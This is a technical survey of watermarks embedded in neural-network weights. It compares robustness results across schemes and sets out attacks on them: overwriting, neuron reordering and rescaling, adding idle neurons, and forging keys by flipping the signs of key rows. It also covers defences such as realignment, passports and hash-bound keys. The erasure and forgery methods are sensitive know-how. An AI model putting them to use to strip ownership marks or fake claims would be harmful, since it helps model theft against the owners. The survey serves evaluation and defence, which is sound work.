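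A report on a fine-tuning test should give the data, learning rate and number of epochs, along with the bit error rate (or the correlation, for a zero-bit mark) and the task error before and after fine-tuning. It should also give the distance of the keyed sums from zero, because the bit error rate can stay at 0% while the sums move closer to zero. When Uchida and colleagues fine-tuned a network on its original data, every bit remained correct but the embedding loss nearly doubled.

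### MPAI's results for two classifiers

MPAI's 2026 specification reports robustness tests on VGG16 and ResNet8, both trained on CIFAR-10. The table covers two of its methods. Direct substitution replaced 512 weights before training, and its cells show the correlation with the inserted values, followed by the relative increase in task error. Cells for the 2017 method, listed as "regularizer", show only the increase in task error, because the extractor read every bit correctly in every test.

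| Modification | VGG16, substitution | VGG16, regularizer | ResNet8, substitution | ResNet8, regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.999; 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.711; 10% | 19% |
| Noise, 0.5 | 0.999; 85% | 67% | 0.681; 263% | 240% |
| Noise, 1 | 0.997; 513% | 407% | 0.625; 364% | 354% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 0.998; 0% | 0% | 0.712; 0% | 0% |
| 8 bits | 0.998; 0% | 0.7% | 0.748; 0% | 0% |
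| 6 bits | 0.998; 1% | 1.3% | 0.747; 2% | 1.7% |
| 4 bits | 0.993; 841% | 9.4% | 0.744; 34% | 13% |
| 2 bits | 0.883; 841% | 765% | 0.644; 341% | 345% |
| Pruning, 20% | 0.998; 0% | 0.5% | 0.748; 4% | 3.1% |
| Pruning, 50% | 0.998; 12% | 10.9% | 0.750; 47% | 73% |
| Pruning, 80% | 0.998; 586% | 476% | 0.732; 272% | 335% |
| Pruning, 90% | 0.998; 841% | 763% | 0.732; 327% | 372% |

These marks appear very robust. With 512 values, a correlation of about 0.07 is enough to pass a test at the 5% level, and the lowest correlation in the table is 0.625.

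Many of the modified networks were useless. After 90% pruning, the regularizer's message was intact in VGG16, but the task error had risen by 763%. Since the original error was about 10.4%, the pruned network was wrong on about 90% of the pictures, no better than random guessing. The test therefore does not show that the message would survive in a copy anyone would want to steal.

Under Lukas and colleagues' five-point rule, the largest acceptable relative increase in error is about 48% for VGG16 and 26% for ResNet8, whose original error was about 19%. The informative tests of the regularizer are therefore those that used noise of up to 0.1, quantization down to 4 bits, and pruning of up to 50% in VGG16 or 20% in ResNet8. The message survived all of these, which is still a good result. VGG16's error rose from about 12% at 50% pruning to about 60% at 80%, and MPAI tested no levels in between,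 so the table doesn't show where the network stopped being usable.

People who prune a network heavily also tend to retrain the remaining weights, as in the compression work that removed up to 78% of the weights in some VGGNet layers. A network that fails immediately after 80% pruning may work again after retraining. MPAI tested pruning and fine-tuning separately. A more realistic test would be to prune the network, retrain it until it works, and then read the watermark.

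The correlations for direct substitution in VGG16 are suspiciously high. If the inserted values had been about as large as the layer's other weights, noise of strength 1 would have lowered the correlation to about 0.71, and 90% pruning to between 0.66 and 0.77, but it stayed above 0.99. A correlation of 0.997 after the noise implies that the inserted values were more than ten times as large as ordinary weights. This would also explain why 4-bit quantization ruined these VGG16 networks but not the ones marked by the regularizer, since a few huge weights stretch the range that the 16 permitted values must cover. If so, much of the mark's robustness came from large values that also made it less secret, and a histogram of the layer might expose it.

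### Why ten more epochs is a weak test

In MPAI's fine-tuning tests, the task error changed by no more than 0.1%, and the correlations barely changed. The tests continued training the networks on data they had already learned, so little change is to be expected.

The learning rate matters as much as the data. Developers usually lower it during training, so resuming a finished run typically means taking very small steps. Uchida and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0008. Multiplying the rate by the number of epochs at each stage and adding the results gives about 7.4 for the whole run. Ten more epochs at the final rate would add 0.008, roughly 1/900 of that total. This is only a rough measure of how far the weights move because the gradients change too, but smaller gradients would make the extra epochs count for even less.

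MPAI's own results for ResNet8 support this. The correlation for values inserted before the first epoch had fallen to 0.713 by the end of the original training, and ten epochs of fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.712. The original training evidently disturbed the mark far more than the fine-tuning test. MPAI inserted some marks at epoch 90, so the original training probably lasted about 100 epochs, in which case the protocol would have allowed about 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

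Raising the learning rate can change whether a watermark survives fine-tuning. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* compares several schemes after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then accuracy in reading the watermark.

| Scheme | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pictures with agreed labels | 90.72%; 100% | 92.43%; 52.31% |
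| DeepIPR, which marks normalization layers | 92.40%; 100% | 92.55%; 70.48% |
| RIGA | 94.43%; 100% | 93.34%; 99.24% |

At the lower rate, all three marks look perfectly robust. At the higher rate, a large part of two marks is lost while the classifier gets slightly better at its task, which is the worst outcome for an owner. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) also reports that its own two marks fall from nearly 99% to 86% and 89%.

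Yao and colleagues detected every NeuralMark watermark after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. But their learning rate was 0.001, so by the rough measure above, their test is equivalent to one epoch at 0.1. Wang and Kerschbaum's test of RIGA is more informative because it shows whether the network is still worth stealing when the mark fails. They kept raising the learning rate until the mark began to fail, and found that the network's performance had dropped significantly by the time the mark was moderately damaged.

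### Comparisons across methods

*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, an early comparison from 2018, ran the same fine-tuning and pruning tests on two white-box and four black-box methods. Lukas and colleagues made a much more thorough comparison in 2021. They let the owner choose among several settings for each watermark and the attacker among several for each attack, so that a watermark would not fail merely because of a poor setting.

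None of the eleven watermarks survived everything. The 2017 mark did well against ordinary modifications, though. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million training pictures, the only modification of the weights that removed it from a usable copy was one designed against marks of this type. Training a separate network on the marked network's answers also removed it, as expected. (Lukas and colleagues call one version of this "transfer learning", but it does not involve retraining the stolen weights on a new task.)

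"Survived" here means only that the watermark stayed above a detection threshold. Lukas and colleagues set each threshold by running the extractor on 20 or 30 unmarked networks per dataset and allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. For the 2017 method, a mark passed with 58 correct bits out of 100. By the capacity formula given earlier, a mark with 42 wrong bits could reliably carry fewer than two message bits. It might support a weak claim of ownership but could not identify one customer among thousands. The low threshold also makes the successful removals more convincing, because those attacks had to reduce the message's bit accuracy almost to chance.

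Other tests of the 2017 method gave different results for fine-tuning on the original task. Li and colleagues found no wrong bits after 20 epochs, and MPAI found none after ten. In the first version of their paper, Tondi and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-40 for ten epochs on 70% of its original data. With a 128-bit message, the extractor misread 6.25% of the bits in the CIFAR-10 network and 9.37% in the traffic-sign network. They found the mark somewhat robust to fine-tuning only at this short message length. The architecture, training settings and message length all seem to matter, so a claim of robustness to fine-tuning means little without the payload.

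De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) covered a wider range of tasks, comparing three white-box methods on four networks that classified images, segmented them or compressed video. They found that none of the methods withstood a reordering of the neurons without an added countermeasure. But newer schemes are still tested mostly by their own developers. In *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) noted that existing comparative studies covered mainly early methods.

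Some recent tests are too easy to show that a watermark is robust. *LineageMark* reports full robustness to five parameter-efficient methods of fine-tuning a language model, but three of them (prefix-tuning, P-tuning and prompt-tuning) leave the model's original weights unchanged, and a fourth changes only the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Its compression tests are more informative. All four embedded watermarks survived 8-bit quantization and random pruning of 40% of the weights, but at 60% pruning only 84% of one watermark's bits survived.

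*MeMark* (2026), which watermarks networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, shows a similar problem. Replacing and retraining the output layer erased a mark stored in that layer. A second mark, stored in the neurons' internal signals, kept a bit error rate of zero, but the test changed only the output layer.

Some robustness results for other kinds of watermark do not apply to watermarks in the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that text watermarks built into language models mostly survive quantization and pruning, because good compression methods are designed to preserve what the model computes. A watermark read directly from the weights is less protected, because many pruning methods for language models score a weight partly by the activations it multiplies and may remove a large marked weight that has little effect on the output.

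## Attacks that erase or forge the watermark

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization damage a watermark by accident. Someone who knows how a scheme works can also attack it deliberately, by embedding another message over the owner's or by rewriting the weights so that the extractor reads from the wrong positions. A dishonest claimant can forge a watermark without changing the model, by making up a key afterwards that appears to fit it perfectly.

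### Overwriting

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues tested overwriting in what they called preliminary experiments. They embedded a 256-bit message in one layer of a classifier, embedded a second 256-bit message in the same layer, and then read the first message again. The last column of the table shows a rough calculation, explained below.

| Averaged weights in the layer | Share of the original message misread | Predicted share |
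|---|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% (79 bits) | 29% |
| 1,152 | 8.6% (22 bits) | 9% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% (1 bit) | 0.8% |

The original message survives better in a larger layer because the attacker's message affects a smaller share of it. The attacker's message consists of 256 keyed sums, so embedding it has to change the averaged weights in only 256 independent directions. A layer with 576 averaged weights has 576 such directions, so the attacker changes about 44% of them. In the largest layer, the attacker changes about 11%, and what the owner stored in the other directions remains intact.

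Let q be the number of new bits divided by the number of averaged weights, and suppose the attacker makes the smallest change that gives the new sums the same size as the owner's. The owner's sums then shrink on average to 1 − q of their original size and gain a random disturbance with a standard deviation of √(q/(1 − q) + q<sup>2</sup>) times that original size. In the smallest layer, 56% of each sum remains and the disturbance is about as large as the original sum, so many signs flip. In the largest, 89% remains and the disturbance is 37%. The calculation does not include the classifier's task, yet it comes close to all three measurements, so the number of weights available for the new bits seems to explain most of the difference.

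Even in the smallest layer, the owner could still detect a known message. An unmarked model would match 177 of 256 bits less than once in a billion comparisons. Reading an unknown serial number would be much harder with so many errors. (An owner can also overwrite a mark deliberately, to measure how much a layer can hold.)

An attacker who adds a watermark without erasing the original ends up with a model that contains both. Yao and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack, because only the owner can produce a copy without the other party's mark. The attacker might instead subtract an invented watermark from the stolen weights and present the result as the unmarked original. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* points out that the owner's mark would still be detectable in that file.

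The attacker can also embed the new message much more strongly than the owner embedded the old one. As a defence, *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a loss term during training so that overwriting the mark causes a large drop in the network's performance. NeuralMark is instead designed to keep the owner's and the attacker's messages in different weights.

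### Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues also warned about network morphism, which changes a network's structure while preserving its function. They left the problem to future work, and it has turned out to be more serious than overwriting. The attacker needs no training data and no training, and the rewritten model performs exactly as well as the stolen one. Three kinds of rewriting matter most:

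- **Reordering** moves the neurons of a layer to new positions and makes the matching change in the next layer.
- **Rescaling** multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0.4 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes 1.2 to the next layer. After doubling and halving, the output is 0.8, the outgoing weight is 1.5, and the contribution is still 1.2.
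- **Adding idle neurons** gives the layer more weights without affecting its result. Two new neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.7 and −0.7 always cancel each other out.

A keyed sum depends on multiplying each weight by the right key number. In the earlier example, the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and the key row 1, −1, 2 give a sum of 0.9. If reordering swaps the first two weights, the sum becomes −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.5, and the bit flips.

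Averaging over the filters, as in the 2017 scheme, solves only part of this problem. It makes the order of the marked layer's own filters irrelevant, but the order of the previous layer's filters still matters. The smallest layer has 576 averaged weights, nine for each of the 64 channels it receives from the previous layer. If an attacker reorders that earlier layer's filters, the 64 groups of nine change places, and the numbers in the key no longer line up with the right weights. Averaging doesn't help with rescaling either, since a filter whose weights are multiplied by 100 will dominate the average. If the earlier layer gains idle filters, the marked layer has more than 576 averaged weights, so the key no longer fits and the extractor can't run.

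Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, attacked nine published schemes by adding idle neurons to the watermarked networks. The schemes included those of Uchida and colleagues, RIGA, DeepSigns and the large-weight method of Liu and colleagues. Most of the extractors stopped working because the layers had the wrong size, so the researchers added a step that removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the size was right. The extracted messages were still close to random. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% more neurons pushed the error rate past the threshold for a failed detection, which ranged from 34.5% to 46.3% across schemes. The attack did not change the networks' performance in any of the nine cases.

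*MeMark* tested the effect of reordering alone on 20 copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights, each marked with a 64-bit message. Before the reordering, the extractor read an average of 59.4 bits correctly, above the 51 needed to pass. All 20 marks had also survived 90% pruning, which ruined the model. Reordering the channels reduced the average to 32.6 bits, almost exactly what guessing gives, and none of the marks passed. A reordering with no downside for the attacker can therefore erase a mark that survives every modification in a standard robustness test.

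### Putting the neurons back in order

Reordering neurons moves the message without destroying it, so an owner who can work out where each neuron went can still read the message. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) proposed returning the neurons to their order at embedding and then running the usual extractor. After such a realignment, all 20 SpikeGPT marks returned to their original scores.

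Realignment is harder if the attacker has also fine-tuned or pruned the model, because the neurons no longer match the originals exactly. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies this case. It reports that some neurons in a network respond in the same way to the same inputs even though their weights are consistently different, which suggests that weights can help to distinguish neurons that behave alike.

Yan and colleagues considered how much a defender must know to undo their attack. Ordinary outlier detection easily finds idle neurons with zero weights, but not those whose weights resemble the rest. A defender who knows exactly how the attack works can merge neurons with proportional incoming weights to restore the original architecture. In the tests, this didn't recover any of the nine watermarks, because the defender couldn't tell how the attacker had rescaled the remaining weights. A defender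 who also has the original marked model can compare the two, recover the order and scale, and read the message.

This makes the attack less alarming than the results for the nine schemes suggest, since an owner has good reason to keep the marked model. Yan and colleagues assume that the verifier usually lacks it, which is fair for many published protocols but seems easy to change. Realignment does make the calculated false-match rate less reliable, though. It finds the arrangement in which a suspect model most resembles the marked one, so it may also make an unrelated model look slightly more similar. The owner should realign some unmarked models in the same way before trusting a threshold.

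### Reading quantities that do not change

An owner can also put the mark in something that a rewrite preserves. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* uses certain frequency components of the filters, which change predictably when the filters are rescaled and reordered. In AlexNet classifiers trained on four datasets, the mark was detectable every time after a random reordering of the marked layer's filters. Reordering is the easy case, however, because a 2017 method already handled it by averaging over the filters.

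Language models allow more kinds of rewriting. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* lists at least four places in a transformer, the usual architecture of these models, where someone can reorder the weights without changing the model's output. It also describes a change to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another and depend on the product of two matrices, W<sub>Q</sub>W<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup>. For any invertible matrix P, an attacker can replace W<sub>Q</sub> with W<sub>Q</sub>P and W<sub>K</sub> with W<sub>K</sub>(P<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>, and P cancels out in the product. With single numbers, this is like replacing 2 × 3 with 10 × 0.6, which also equals 6.

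*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* uses this product to calculate a matrix of invariants for its mark. The embedder then changes the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens so that the invariants multiplied by these embeddings, after a secret reordering, give zero. To detect the mark, the owner compares the result for the secret reordering with the results for random ones. A position matches if the secret reordering ranks among the best 20%, and the mark counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 positions match.

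After fine-tuning, about 80% of the positions matched in the better models. If the positions are independent, the owner would detect the mark 99.96% of the time. The chance that any of 100,000 other users' keys would also pass is 0.007%. But the invariants handle only changes such as P. The attacker can still reorder the numbers within every embedding, so the owner first has to restore their order by comparing them with the original embedding table.

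The 512-bit scheme in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* instead uses these rewrites to embed its message, which it stores in the order and scale of the weights. An attacker who reorders the same weights again erases the part stored in their order. The proposed remedy is to spread the mark over several kinds of rewriting, so that an attacker who repeats one leaves the others intact. This should work against a careless attacker, but one who applies every kind would probably erase the whole message.

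### Forging a key

The 2017 scheme gives the simplest example of forging. Suppose a dishonest claimant wants to extract a chosen 256-bit message from a model that nobody marked. The claimant draws a random key of 256 rows and runs the extractor. About half the extracted bits will differ from the chosen message. For each of those bits, the claimant multiplies the corresponding key row by −1, which reverses the sign of the weighted sum and flips the bit. For example, the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give −0.4 with the row 1, 1, −1, and 0.4 with the row −1, −1, 1.

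The claimant gets a perfect 256-bit match without changing any weights. The key looks no different from an honest one, because the normal distribution is symmetric, so a row with its signs reversed is as likely as the original.

The false-match formula gives a perfect match on 256 bits a chance of 9 in 10<sup>78</sup>, but it applies only to a key chosen in advance. If the claimant could adjust the key afterwards, the chance is 1 and the match is not evidence. Adding more bits doesn't help, since the claimant can reverse 2,000 rows as easily as 200.

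A claimant can discard rows with small sums when forging a key, so a verifier cannot rely on sums being closer to zero than those of a real mark to recognise a forgery. About 4.6% of random rows give a sum more than two standard deviations from zero, so collecting 256 of them takes roughly 5,600 draws. Yao and colleagues forged keys more directly, by freezing the model and training the key until it produced a random message. They obtained a 100% match against both the 2017 method and the majority-vote method of Li, Zhao and colleagues.

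Watermarks in a network's internal activity can also be forged. *MeMark* reads each bit from a chosen neuron at a chosen moment while the network processes a secret input. On an unmarked model, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits. A claimant who could optimise only the secret input matched 18, and one who could also choose the neurons and the bits after inspecting the model matched all 32.

One remedy is to make claimants prove that their key existed before the dispute, for example by registering it. The other is to restrict which keys count as valid, so that nobody can adjust one to fit. Requiring every key to come from a public random-number generator, started with a number the claimant chooses, is too weak a rule for short messages. With 64 bits and a tolerance of 25%, about one key in 25,000 passes by chance, and a laptop could find one quickly. The calculation must therefore account for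 the number of keys a claimant could have tried, which can run into the trillions, just as it accounted for the number of suspect models.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Digital Passport*, restricted keys by tying them to the network's performance. Many networks contain normalization layers, which multiply each channel by a scale and add a shift. Training normally sets these numbers. In a passport layer, the program instead calculates them from the weights of the previous layer and a secret input called the passport, such as a random pattern or a set of chosen pictures:

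scale = average of (W ∗ passport)

W stands for the previous layer's weights and ∗ for convolution. The shift comes from a similar formula with its own passport. The network works only with the right passport, so a claimant has to show that passport in addition to any matching message. On CIFAR-10, the protected network with the valid passport was about as accurate as an unprotected one, at around 92%. Fake passports reduced its accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing.

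Fan and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original training data, keeps the other weights fixed and trains the missing scales and shifts directly. The attacker recovered almost the full 92% when the passport determined only the scale, but reached no more than 70% when it determined the shift or both.

This makes forgery harder but does not prove it impossible. The formula for the scale is linear, and a passport usually contains many more numbers than there are channels, so someone who finds scales and shifts that work can, in principle, solve for a passport that produces them. According to Yao and colleagues, *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) argues that tying a passport to performance does not stop forgery. The paper proposes also linking the passport to the watermark through a hash function.

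Passports don't protect the mark against rewriting either. Yan and colleagues attacked DeepIPR, a later version of the method, in a ResNet-18 classifier. After they added 50% more neurons, 51% of the message was wrong, but the classifier's accuracy was still 67.94%.

### How NeuralMark restricts the key

NeuralMark hashes the owner's key with SHAKE-256 to produce the watermark message, and uses the message to select the weights that carry it. A verifier accepts an ownership claim only if enough extracted bits match the message and the message is the hash of the key.

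Reversing a row no longer works under these rules, because any change to the key, however small, changes about half the bits of the hash. A forger who reverses one row to correct one bit gets a different message, which also selects different weights, and has to start again with all 256 bits. Training the key fails for a similar reason. The hash doesn't show which small change would bring the message closer to a match, so training has no gradient to follow and the forger can only guess.

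The message has to select the weights, because using a hash alone would still allow forgery. Yao and colleagues consider a scheme in which the message is the hash of the key, but the owner chooses the weights separately and keeps the choice secret. A forger could then use a key with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each bit depends on the sign of a single weight. The forger would hash this key to get the message, then choose a positive weight for each 1 and a negative weight for each 0. Both checks would succeed. The forger can't choose the weights this way in NeuralMark, because the hash determines which ones are used.

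The threshold then has to be strict enough to defeat guessing. If each bit of a guess matches with probability one half, the chance that at least a share ρ of n bits match is

2<sup>−n</sup> Σ C(n, i), with i running from 0 to n − ⌈ρn⌉

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i wrong bits out of n. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 raises the threshold from 88.28% to 88.29%. That tiny difference requires one more matching bit and lowers the chance to about 2<sup>−129</sup>.

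In the experiments, ten random forgeries matched an average of 48.56% of the bits in a CIFAR-10 network and 49.41% in a CIFAR-100 network. Ten attempts are too few to confirm a chance of 2<sup>−129</sup>, but they show no bias in the extracted bits. Forgeries against Liu and colleagues' method also matched about 50% of the bits. That method has no key to adjust, so its security against forgery depends on whether a claimant can choose the message after reading the weights.

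### Results against overwriting

The same filter limits overwriting. After four rounds, an attacker with a different message should use only about one in sixteen of the owner's weights. Yao and colleagues measured this overlap for five counterfeit messages, and it fell towards zero as they added rounds.

They then watermarked ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and had an attacker retrain them on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs while embedding a new message. The attacker knew which layer to target. The table gives the accuracy of the NeuralMark network after the attack and the share of the original message that each scheme still read correctly. λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001 unless a row gives another value.

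| Attack | Accuracy | NeuralMark | Uchida and colleagues | Li, Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48.8% |
| λ = 100 | 93.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| λ = 1,000 | 93.1% | 100% | 53.9% | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| Learning rate 0.005 | 91.8% | 99.6% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 50.0% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 91.6% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 49.6% |
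| Learning rate 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.3% | 54.3% | 53.1% |

Even the weakest attack erased the message embedded by Liu and colleagues' method, which had survived retraining well. This is probably because the method always uses the largest weights, so the attacker's message goes into the same weights as the owner's. The 2017 method held up until the attacker's λ was 100 times the owner's, and at 1,000 times, message recovery was close to chance. A strong overwriting attack barely reduced the model's accuracy.

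Changing λ did not affect NeuralMark's watermark, but raising the learning rate did. At a rate of 0.01, the watermark still passed its threshold, and the network lost about two percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the same retraining without a new message left 96.9% of the bits correct, so the attacker's message caused somewhat more than half of the errors and retraining caused the rest. At 0.1, the attack erased the watermark, but the network also lost much of its usefulness.

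Too much filtering can weaken the protection, because it leaves fewer weights to average. At a learning rate of 0.01, 92.2% of the message survived with four rounds of filtering, 94.9% with six and 89.8% with eight. The protection also depends on the attacker using a similar filter. An attacker who disturbed the whole layer instead would affect all of the owner's weights, and would be limited mainly by the harm to the network.

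### Results on 13 architectures

Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in eleven image classifiers and two versions of GPT-2, an older language model. The extractor read every message without error. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the classifiers and BLEU for GPT-2. BLEU measures from 0 to 100 how closely generated sentences match reference sentences.

| Architecture | Without a mark | With NeuralMark |
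|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.24 | 68.57 |
| VGG-13 | 72.71 | 71.49 |
| VGG-16 | 72.75 | 72.61 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.71 | 60.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.23 | 76.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.06 | 77.03 |
| WideResNet-50 | 59.67 | 58.41 |
| MobileNet-V3-L | 61.11 | 61.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.07 | 39.22 |
| Swin-V2-B | 52.99 | 53.57 |
| Swin-V2-S | 55.88 | 55.87 |
| GPT-2-S | 69.36 | 69.59 |
| GPT-2-M | 68.70 | 67.73 |

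The classifiers lost 0.14 percentage points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.26 to a gain of 0.69. Differences of that size are common between training runs of the same network, so the watermark's effect is probably small.

These results cover forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, the four threats that Yao and colleagues consider. Their threat model leaves out rewrites that preserve the network's function, such as reordering or adding neurons. Both threaten NeuralMark's list of weights, since even a single extra neuron near the start would shift everything after it. The owner would have to realign a suspect model with the original before applying the filter.

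## Calculating the trade-off between payload, accuracy and robustness

In the overwriting tests on NeuralMark, the attack that erased the message also lowered the network's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. An owner would like to embed enough bits that nobody can make the message unreadable without greatly reducing the copied network's accuracy. In *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many bits this takes and how much accuracy the owner loses by embedding them.

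### The watermark as a noisy channel

One way to calculate the trade-off is to treat the watermark as a communication channel. The owner sends L bits by embedding them in the weights, the thief's modifications introduce errors, and the verifier receives whatever the extractor reads. The channel's capacity is the largest number of message bits that can be sent reliably with the best possible error-correcting code.

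A thief can always destroy the message by destroying the network, so the definition needs a limit on the damage. Let δ be the largest loss of performance that the thief will accept. The capacity is then

C(δ, L) = min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>p(m)</sub> I(m; m̂)

Here θ is any modification of the weights with a loss to the thief of at most δ, m is the embedded string, and m̂ is the string the extractor reads afterwards. The mutual information I(m; m̂) measures, in bits, how much m̂ reveals about m. The owner chooses p(m), how often to use each string, to maximize this information, and the thief chooses θ to minimize it.

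Capacity cannot exceed L. It falls as δ rises, because a thief who accepts more damage has more modifications to choose from. If the owner embeds and reads each bit independently, capacity cannot fall as L rises, because the checker can always ignore the extra bits.

Nobody can search through every possible modification, so Li, Zhao and colleagues relate capacity to the bit error rate, which is easy to measure. Suppose the worst modification within the limit flips a share e of the bits at random. Each message then turns into one of about 2<sup>L·H(e)</sup> likely strings, where H is the binary entropy from the false-match formula. The checker can tell two messages apart only if their sets of likely strings do not overlap. Since there are 2<sup>L</sup> strings in total, there is room for about 2<sup>L</sup> / 2<sup>L·H(e)</sup> messages. This gives the limit mentioned earlier for error-correcting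 codes:

C ≤ L(1 − H(e))

For 1,024 embedded bits, the limit is as follows.

| Share of bits wrong | Wrong bits | Message bits that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 10 | 941 |
| 5% | 51 | 731 |
| 10% | 102 | 544 |
| 20% | 205 | 285 |
| 30% | 307 | 122 |
| 40% | 410 | 30 |

The first errors reduce capacity the most. At a 5% error rate, only 51 bits are wrong, but the capacity falls by 293 bits because the checker can't identify which ones they are.

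The formula assumes that the errors follow no pattern. If they always occurred in pairs of neighbouring bits, 1,024 bits with 20% errors could carry 654 message bits instead of 285, because an error in one bit would mean that its neighbour was also wrong.

### How long the message has to be

A longer message tolerates more errors, but embedding it costs the owner more accuracy. Let J be the number of bits in the owner's identity and F(L) the accuracy that the owner loses by embedding L bits. Let Δ be the loss, compared with the unmarked network, at which a copy is no longer worth protecting. The owner needs the smallest L for which

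F(L) + (smallest δ at which C(δ, L) ≤ J) ≥ Δ

The second term is the accuracy that the thief must give up to make the identity unreadable. The small loss of accuracy from the owner's watermark also counts, because the thief starts with the marked network.

For example, suppose the owner wants to protect every copy whose accuracy is up to 3 percentage points below the unmarked network's, and the watermark lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Erasing it must then lower accuracy by at least another 2.6 points. If the thief can erase it and lose only 1.5 points, the stolen copy is just 1.9 points below the unmarked network and still worth having, so the owner needs a longer message.

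Even without an attack, the message needs at least J bits to hold the identity. But embedding a very long message can by itself lower the network's accuracy by Δ, which would make the marked network no better than a copy not worth protecting.

### The cost in six schemes

Li, Zhao and colleagues applied this calculation to ResNet-50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a 1,024-bit identity. They chose that length to match DSA-1024, a digital signature standard. However, the 1,024 refers to the size of a number in the public key, and the signatures usually have only 320 bits, so a shorter identity could be enough.

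Three of the six schemes tested are white-box: the regularizer method of Uchida and colleagues, ST-DM, and MTLSign, which reads each bit from the network's internal activations for a secret picture. The other three read the message from the labels the network gives to secret pictures. Each label provides three bits, since ten classes can represent all eight three-bit strings.

The researchers measured capacity with an attack they call adversarial overwriting. Unlike in ordinary overwriting, the attacker has the owner's key and uses it to embed a random message, while training on 10% of the original data to preserve accuracy. They recorded the accuracy and the bit error rate after each step until half the bits were wrong. This attack destroyed the message while reducing accuracy less than fine-tuning or pruning did.

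Each cell in the table gives the minimum message length in bits, then the accuracy the owner loses in percentage points.

| Scheme | Protects copies up to 1% worse | Up to 2% worse | Up to 3% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularizer method | 1,600; 0.30 | 2,100; 0.33 | 3,600; 0.42 |
| ST-DM | 3,900; 0.38 | at least 8,192; 0.79 | at least 8,192; 0.79 |
| MTLSign | 1,300; 0.16 | 1,600; 0.20 | 1,900; 0.24 |
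| Secret pictures with an added pattern | 1,500; 0.13 | 1,900; 0.17 | 4,100; 0.36 |
| Ordinary training pictures | 1,800; 0.16 | 2,800; 0.24 | 5,000; 0.43 |
| Pictures near the boundary between classes | 1,450; 0.12 | 1,850; 0.16 | 2,800; 0.25 |

With the regularizer method, a 1,600-bit message can carry the identity with up to about 109 wrong bits (6.8%), and a 3,600-bit message can do so with up to about 709 (19.7%). Protecting copies that are up to 3% worse, instead of 1%, therefore more than doubles the message length but lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by only another 0.12 points.

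ST-DM did worst, although it had fitted more bits into each weight than the regularizer method when nobody attacked the network. The number of bits an owner can embed is therefore a poor guide to how many will survive an attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues regard ST-DM as a covert version of the regularizer method and attribute its low capacity to a conflict with secrecy. A more direct explanation is that its narrow stripes leave little margin for error.

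MTLSign needed the shortest messages, but using pictures near the class boundary lowered accuracy less at the 1% and 2% levels because each embedded bit lowered it less.

The reported accuracy losses are less precise than they look. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that the regularizer lowers accuracy by 0.296 ± 0.003 points at the 1% level, but this margin appears to reflect only the uncertainty in the message length. It equals the loss from embedding 50 more bits and leaves out the variation between training runs, which can easily reach a few tenths of a point. For most of the schemes, the loss is also almost exactly proportional to the message length, so the figures probably come from a fitted line. They are good evidence that the loss is small, but weak evidence about which scheme lowers accuracy least.

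### Reading the message with many altered keys

Li, Zhao and colleagues also measured the benefit of the repeated readings described earlier, in which the checker makes small random changes to the weights and takes a majority vote on every bit. The vote is meant to catch thieves who stop altering the weights as soon as the message becomes unreadable. It builds on *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which limits how much damage an attacker can do with weight changes below a given size.

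A checker with only black-box access can't change the weights, so the researchers changed the key instead. They generated 10,000 random changes to the marked network's weights and matched each one with a change to the key that had the same effect on the watermark term. They then trained a small network to generate more such key changes. The checker reads the message with 100 altered keys and takes a majority vote. This doesn't reduce the marked network's accuracy, because the embedding stays the same.

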